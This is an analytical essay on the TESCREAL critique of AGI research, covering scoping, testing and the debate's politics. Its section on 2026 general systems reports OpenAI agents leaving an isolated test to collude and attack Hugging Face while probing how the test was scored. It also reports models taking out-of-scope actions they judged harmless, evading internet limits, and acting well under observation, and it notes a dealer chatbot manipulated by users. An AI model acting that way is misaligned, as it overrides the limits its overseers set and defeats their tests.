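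The evidence that these problems exist is good, but the evidence that pursuing AGI makes them worse is weaker. The paper relies mostly on earlier studies of AI research as a whole. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix (2025), in the interview *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. A researcher could test whether pursuing AGI makes the problems worse by checking whether papers that aim at AGI make more claims that later fail than similar papers that don't.

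Some of the paper's examples also show how much harm narrow systems can do, including image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas and software that predicts who will commit a crime. Both had a defined task, so the companies could have tested them properly, but they either did not or sold them anyway. Giving a system a defined task therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will test it properly.

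### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, focuses more on what the promise of AGI lets people avoid discussing. In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve any problem seems to deserve priority over every other solution. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people are not organised to solve climate change, so the world should build more data centres and let AI solve it.

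Schmidt does not explain how AGI would cut emissions, whereas people selling earlier technological fixes had to explain how their products would work. Countries already know several ways to cut emissions but disagree about who should pay, and a more intelligent machine would not by itself settle that disagreement. This criticism applies however soon AGI arrives.

AI Now also argues that the promise of AGI moves authority from people who know a field to people who know AI. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and their position is weaker if everyone expects AI to do their whole job soon. Globaia describes how Lesan, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who believed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, according to its chief technology officer. Research at the time found that the large models were poor at those languages. This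 is one man's account, and it concerns the models of three years ago, but it shows how a promise of generality can hurt a scoped product that works better.

AI Now's argument is weaker where it relies on AGI being far away. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also dismisses tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, as measures of a narrow skill. The survey dates from early 2025, and general systems have improved greatly since then.

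### Tool AI

Some of the people who warn of extinction have also long wanted to give up AGI, though AI Now thinks their warnings help the industry by making its products sound all-powerful. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for assuming that a powerful AI must act on its own. He proposed building "tools" instead, like a map application that suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. In 2019 Eric Drexler of Bostrom's Oxford institute described a future in which many specialised AI services together do what people expect of a superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio is trying to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals.

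Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to Gebru and Torres's position. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argued that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that companies should build systems that lack at least one of them. His institute made the same distinction between AI tools and superintelligence in its October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It said that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, and proposed a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

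The two sides agree that some systems are untestable. In April 2024, the month Gebru and Torres published their paper, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and two others wrote in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". Their reason was different from Gebru and Torres's. They feared that a sufficiently capable agent would recognise a test and behave well until it was over, or do damage during the test. They wanted governments to ban companies from building such agents. Stating what an agent is for would not remove this danger, because an agent with only one task could still deceive its testers.

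Gebru and Torres want to restrict a system's purpose, while Karnofsky wants to restrict its ability to act on its own. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but can't take other actions is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, yet Gebru and Torres would still call it unscoped. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes when faulty software sent unintended orders. That software had a narrow purpose but acted on its own, so it would fail Karnofsky's test.

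Some dangerous systems would satisfy both. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it suggested 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The program was narrow and only made suggestions. Someone who fears extinction would therefore care what a system's stated use is, not just that it has one.

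The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2016 that AI tools would become agents, because people would pay more for a system that completed tasks itself. He has been right so far. Since ChatGPT's release, companies have enabled chatbots to browse the web, run programs and work for hours without supervision.

### Scoped products built on general models

Giving up general systems would mean losing tools that do many specific jobs well, including jobs too small for anyone to build a product for. No company will design and certify a separate program to help an Amharic speaker appeal a parking fine in Ohio, for example. A single model can also use what it learns from one task to do better at another, a benefit that separate programs would miss.

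Khlaaf offers a compromise. She agrees that nobody can assess a general model for all its possible uses, but she thinks a company should assess the risks of each intended use rather than give up building the model. For example, a hospital might use a general model only to draft discharge letters. It could then collect 1,000 past cases, decide which errors matter, and have doctors check the drafts, much as the makers of the retinal scanner did. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes similar work for aircraft systems that learn from data. Engineers list the parameters that define the operating conditions and sort the kinds of data the system could encounter in service, then use both to decide what the model must be able to do.

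However, limiting a product's scope doesn't limit the scope of the model inside it. In 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in California put a chatbot based on ChatGPT on its website to answer customers' questions. Visitors got it to write computer code, and one got it to produce a message agreeing to sell him a new car for a dollar. The consultancy Codethink quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that a component can be "perfectly safe" in one system and not in another. By her reasoning, an AI company's tests of its model cannot replace the hospital's tests of its letters, and the hospital should test again whenever the company changes the model.

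Hospitals also usually rely on a doctor to catch mistakes. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) points out that partial automation of such work has relied on human oversight, while developers are now giving AI systems more autonomy. A doctor who has approved 500 good letters may not read the next one carefully, so the test should include the doctor as well as the model.

### What general systems did in 2026

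Gebru and Torres did not foresee how well general systems would do by 2026. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest problems was about 5% in July 2025. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected and slightly smaller set. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% in March and 62.7% for Astra in September. Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with extra software features designed by OpenAI.

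These results count against the claim that general models do everything badly, and they show that testers can measure a general model's abilities. But the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% supports Leveson, because the same model behaved very differently with different software around it. A puzzle score also counts only correct solutions, not what else a system might do to reach them.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

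The agents had a stated task and environment but left that environment, which shows that writing down a limit does not enforce it. The case also supports the claim that general systems are hard to test, though more for Cohen and colleagues' reason than for Gebru and Torres's, because the test itself caused the damage.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, measured this kind of failure in simulations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it went ahead after testers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its scope but did it anyway because it judged the action harmless. The institute tested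 Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

Testers can thus examine a general model for one particular hazard and compare it with its predecessors, which answers part of the testing argument. Such tests can reveal a danger, but a model that passes them may still be dangerous in ways nobody has thought to test.

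In late September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to make an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits.

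A defender of general systems can point out that OpenAI tested the model, found a fault and held it back, as a careful engineer should. A critic can reply that the company found the fault only after building the model, and that the more persistent version was worse at obeying limits. Both points are fair, but OpenAI and Gebru and Torres use "scope" in different senses. Gebru and Torres mean the purpose a system is built for, while Jain means what a user has allowed it to do on one occasion. A handyman who can do a hundred different jobs can still leave the wiring alone when asked to fix a tap. GPT-6.1 Astra could not be trusted to keep to such limits, and a system built for a single job could have the same fault.

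The agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September shows why the limits must also be physical. According to Mint, it reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

### Making the proposal binding

Gebru and Torres address their proposal to researchers. If one laboratory took their advice, its rivals could keep working on AGI and hire any of its engineers who disagreed. The Food and Drug Administration avoids this problem with medical devices because its rules apply to everyone who sells them in the United States. A government could similarly require AI companies to list the uses they advertise, test their products for each use, and pay for the harm when an advertised use goes wrong.

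People would still use assistants for things that nobody had listed. Similarly, American doctors are free to prescribe drugs for uses that regulators have not approved, and about one in five prescriptions is for such a use. But most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms lack the training that lets a doctor judge whether an unapproved use makes sense.

A rule about products would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's agents carried it out in an internal test. To prevent another one, governments would have to regulate how companies train and test their systems, as the treaty proposals from AI safety researchers would.

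## How the critique spread in the press, universities and politics

Journalists were writing about TESCREAL a year before Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in *First Monday*. On 1 May 2023 the Washington Spectator published Dave Troy's guide to the word, presented as an explanation of "Silicon Valley's rightward turn". By mid-June, according to Torres's essay in Truthdig, the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had also used or investigated it. Troy's phrase describes Elon Musk and Peter Thiel but not effective altruists, most of whom are left of centre.

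### Andreessen's profile and the mainstream press

For a while in 2023, the Twitter profile of Marc Andreessen, one of the tech industry's best-known investors, read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". He may have been joking at the critics' expense. People often adopt a hostile label to annoy whoever invented it, as British campaigners for women's votes did with "suffragette", which a newspaper had coined to mock them. Andreessen knew the word and didn't mind applying it to himself, but it's unclear which of the seven movements he had in mind. A longtermist could hardly have written his manifesto that October, which listed "existential risk" among its enemies, along with "tech ethics".

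The novelist Charles Stross took up the critique in Scientific American that December, complaining that billionaires were trying to build the science fiction they had read as boys. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that these billionaires had done a great deal for society. He defended what they built but did not address the history of their ideas. By June 2024 Brennan thought the concept was "beginning to go mainstream", and two months later Charlie Hebdo explained it to French readers.

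The term TESCREAL still needed explaining in 2025. When Tribune, a British socialist magazine, interviewed Torres that year, the interviewer suspected that most readers would not know what Extropianism and Cosmism, two of the ideologies in the acronym, were, and admitted to not having known either.

Also in 2025, Tech Policy Press, an online magazine for people who work on technology regulation, ran the series "Ideologies of Control" with the research institute Data & Society. It included Torres's essay on "digital eugenics". The series was about technology companies' power and a crisis of democracy, a more urgent subject than rich men's unusual beliefs. By then Musk had spent several months cutting government agencies for President Trump, so readers had a new reason to care what he believed.

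### Gebru's Right Livelihood Award

On 30 September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel Prize". BOL News' *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award* (2026) reports that the foundation chose her for challenging concentrated power in the AI industry, co-founding the group Black in AI, setting up her own institute, and studying bias and the harms of large language models. These reasons do not include the bundle thesis. The award adds to Gebru's authority, which helps the thesis draw attention, but it is not evidence for the thesis's claims about Julian Huxley or the Extropians.

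The coverage gave her a large audience for a simpler argument that requires no knowledge of transhumanism. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she told Democracy Now! that Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws.

In November, Duran (2026) asked Timnit Gebru in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* how talk of a godlike AI had come to dominate the news. Gebru blamed the money going into the field. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic were talking up the danger because they wanted defence contracts and were about to sell shares to the public, and added that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Her explanation is hard to test because it fits both a share sale and its postponement. She also thought the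 warnings carried a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and disaster if anyone else does. That is a fair reading of Musk, who has founded two AI companies while warning about AI, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build a superintelligence.

### Books with a related argument

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, covers nearly the same people as Gebru and Torres in *More Everything Forever* (2025), but he spends more time on whether these people's plans could work. A city on Mars, for example, would have to cope with toxic soil, little air and no magnetic field to keep off radiation. Unlike the ancestry of the beliefs, such obstacles bear on whether the beliefs are true. A reviewer in Lawfare praises the book but notes that it is about the idea of AI and covers little about AI as a working technology. The book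 is therefore of limited use to a reader who wants to know whether a particular system is dangerous.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna focus more on what companies claim for their products than on where the founders got their ideas. They prefer to call chatbots "synthetic text extrusion machines", a name the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian recommended to its readers. Bender (2026) objects to the term "artificial intelligence" because it makes separate, purpose-built systems for folding proteins, playing chess and translating languages sound like one flexible machine. Her objection is weaker for the newest general models, which translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems with the same set of weights. It also closely resembles Brennan's complaint that the name TESCREAL makes separate movements sound like one, so anyone convinced by one argument has reason to take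 the other seriously.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI based on hundreds of interviews, with reporting from countries including Kenya and Chile. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour and justified this as progress. In her account, the belief in AGI gives AI companies a similar justification for what they take. Her argument does not depend on whether that belief came from eugenicists or from marketing.

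Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, traces a different ancestry in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). In an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, she says rule by machine developed largely by accident over two centuries, until a few men who run huge companies began to pursue it deliberately. She finds the origins of their politics in Technocracy Incorporated, a 1930s movement that wanted scientists and engineers to govern without elections, money or politicians. It also wanted to replace people's names with numbers. Joshua Haldeman, who led the movement in Canada and moved to South Africa after the country adopted apartheid, was Elon Musk's grandfather.

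The family connection is striking, but it is weak evidence on its own. Haldeman died in 1974, when Musk was two, so if Musk learned of his grandfather's ideas, he learned of them from someone else. Lepore's stronger evidence is what Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Altman say about the science fiction they loved as boys. She thinks they misread it, taking H. G. Wells's anti-imperialist *The War of the Worlds* as a manual for conquering planets. Her genealogy and Gebru and Torres's could both be partly right, since one person can take ideas from both technocrats and transhumanists. But if technocracy explains Musk's politics well enough, critics have less reason to explain them through eugenics.

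### What scholars do with the thesis

Citation counts are a poor measure of how well the thesis has held up, because a paper that assumes the thesis counts as much as one that tests it. Several of the works that use the thesis assume it is true. Neşe Devenot applied it to psychedelic medicine in December 2023, four months before the *First Monday* paper came out. Devenot called the bundle the "backbone" of an elitist worldview that promotes psychedelics. Other early uses appeared in a journal of AI ethics and in one on biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things. Gebru and Torres's thesis is about the history and sociology of AI, so people in those fields are better placed to check it than researchers who study psilocybin.

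Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, combine the TESCREAL thesis with Sylvia Wynter's argument that Europeans mistook their own ideal of "Man" for humanity. They infer that the utopia the movements promise leaves out Black and other marginalised people, and argue that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic. They also write that most of the bundle's proponents share a fantasy of creating superintelligence and are driven by the threat of apocalypse to build it first, even if some have called for temporary halts. Yudkowsky, however, has proposed an indefinite halt. The argument about catastrophe does not depend on this claim about the proponents' motives. AI safety researchers usually define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, and someone can ask why slavery or segregation should fall outside that definition without settling who belonged to which movement.

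Careless grouping can also lead scholars into mistakes. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies use uncertain futures and longtermist ethics to justify sacrifices today. It quotes the claim that slowing AI down costs lives and is "a form of murder" as an example of a longtermist obligation. That claim comes from Andreessen's manifesto and is about deaths that AI could have prevented. It does not depend on the far future, and the longtermist calculation in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" favours delay.

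Some scholars have tested or criticised parts of the thesis, including Dunér on the link to Huxley's eugenics and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues on the concept of AGI. Much of the direct criticism has appeared in magazines and blogs. In May 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that TESCREAL was "highly polemical" and ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which answers the complaint about tone but not the one about history. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning supports Lazar's point about history.

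### Why policy staff avoid the subject

In her September 2026 essay, Maréchal tries to explain why people who work on technology policy rarely discuss these ideologies. She admits that until 2025 she thought arguing with people she calls "kooks" was a waste of time. Most political and media elites avoid the subject, she writes, and their staff infer from this silence that it can't be important. Some of her peers in campaigning organisations told her that the acronym was a "turn-off".

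She is happy to use other names. Becker writes of "the ideology of technological salvation", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff of "The Mindset". Maréchal prefers "AI cult" and "technofascism", and Duran calls his podcast *The Nerd Reich*. Becker's phrase describes a belief, so a reader can ask whether a given person holds it. Maréchal's terms are easier to remember than "TESCREAL", but a congressional aide who finds the acronym off-putting will probably be no more willing to say "AI cult" to a company's lobbyist.

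Shazeda Ahmed offers another explanation in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She thinks American policymakers fear any critique of technology because they closely associate technology with progress and American dominance. If so, a better name than TESCREAL would not help much. Another possible explanation is that the history is of little use to legislators, who can require companies to report accidents or pay for them without deciding whether Altman is a transhumanist.

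Critics in Europe have made a version of the argument that fits this kind of work better. Shrishak, in *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, describes a letter warning that the claims of technology bosses follow "their financial imperatives and not rigorous science", and urges policymakers to stop talking about AGI and superintelligence. Officials can check a company's finances more easily than the ideas that influenced its founder. But the advice goes too far if it stops officials preparing for systems that get out of their developers' control, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, look for Silicon Valley's ideas in the EU's approach to regulating AI from 2019 to 2025. Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as technical ones, and many people with no interest in posthumans share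 it.

None of this shows that the TESCREAL critique has changed a law. To show that, a researcher would need to find a bill or vote that changed after lawmakers heard the argument, and give some reason to think that ordinary worries about jobs, privacy or monopoly would not have led to the same change.

### The attack on effective altruism from the right

Opponents of AI regulation also claim that a rich and secretive movement is behind AI safety. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru used the same term on Democracy Now! a year later. Both think AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit, but Sacks objected to state laws that he thought would hurt startups, while Gebru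 wants courts and regulators to hold the companies liable.

The attack from the right had more powerful backers. Sacks worked in the White House, which in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Andreessen's firm had helped to start Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Sacks's side got policies it wanted, but the industry's dislike of regulation could have produced them without any claims about effective altruists.

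A man who once called himself a TESCREAList was paying to defeat a law that AI safety groups supported, which is a problem for the bundle thesis. Torres can still say that the two sides want a similar future, but a lawmaker deciding how to vote would learn more from knowing which side supports the bill.

### AI ethics and AI safety researchers

Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI and not about climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. The exchange reflects much of the disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety. Musk was focused on the risk of extinction, while Gebru was concerned about a harm already affecting the people who had done least to cause it.

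The quarrel became bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on language models that led to Gebru's departure from Google. She and her co-authors replied that the letter was heavily influenced by longtermism and ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media. Supporters of a pause could have backed those laws too, but the argument soon turned to ideology.

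*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists the accusations that followed. AI ethics researchers said that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way. Some traced every concern about alignment to eugenics, and said the TESCREAL ideologies left the field without moral or intellectual legitimacy. Someone who believes this has little reason to read an alignment paper, even one reporting an experiment they could repeat. The article argues that dividing people who work on AI into two hostile camps misrepresents their views, and suggests ways to keep the disagreement from hardening.

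Cooperation has been easier on narrow questions. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking AI companies not to sue or ban outsiders who test their models in good faith. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who thinks AGI is a bad goal for research, helped write the proposal behind the letter. Someone testing for racial bias needs this protection as much as someone testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

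In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. AI safety groups, civil rights organisations, child-safety campaigners and 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan. The opponents did not have to agree about superintelligence, because each had some state law it wanted to keep. Writing a federal law together would be harder, because they would have to decide which harms it should cover first.
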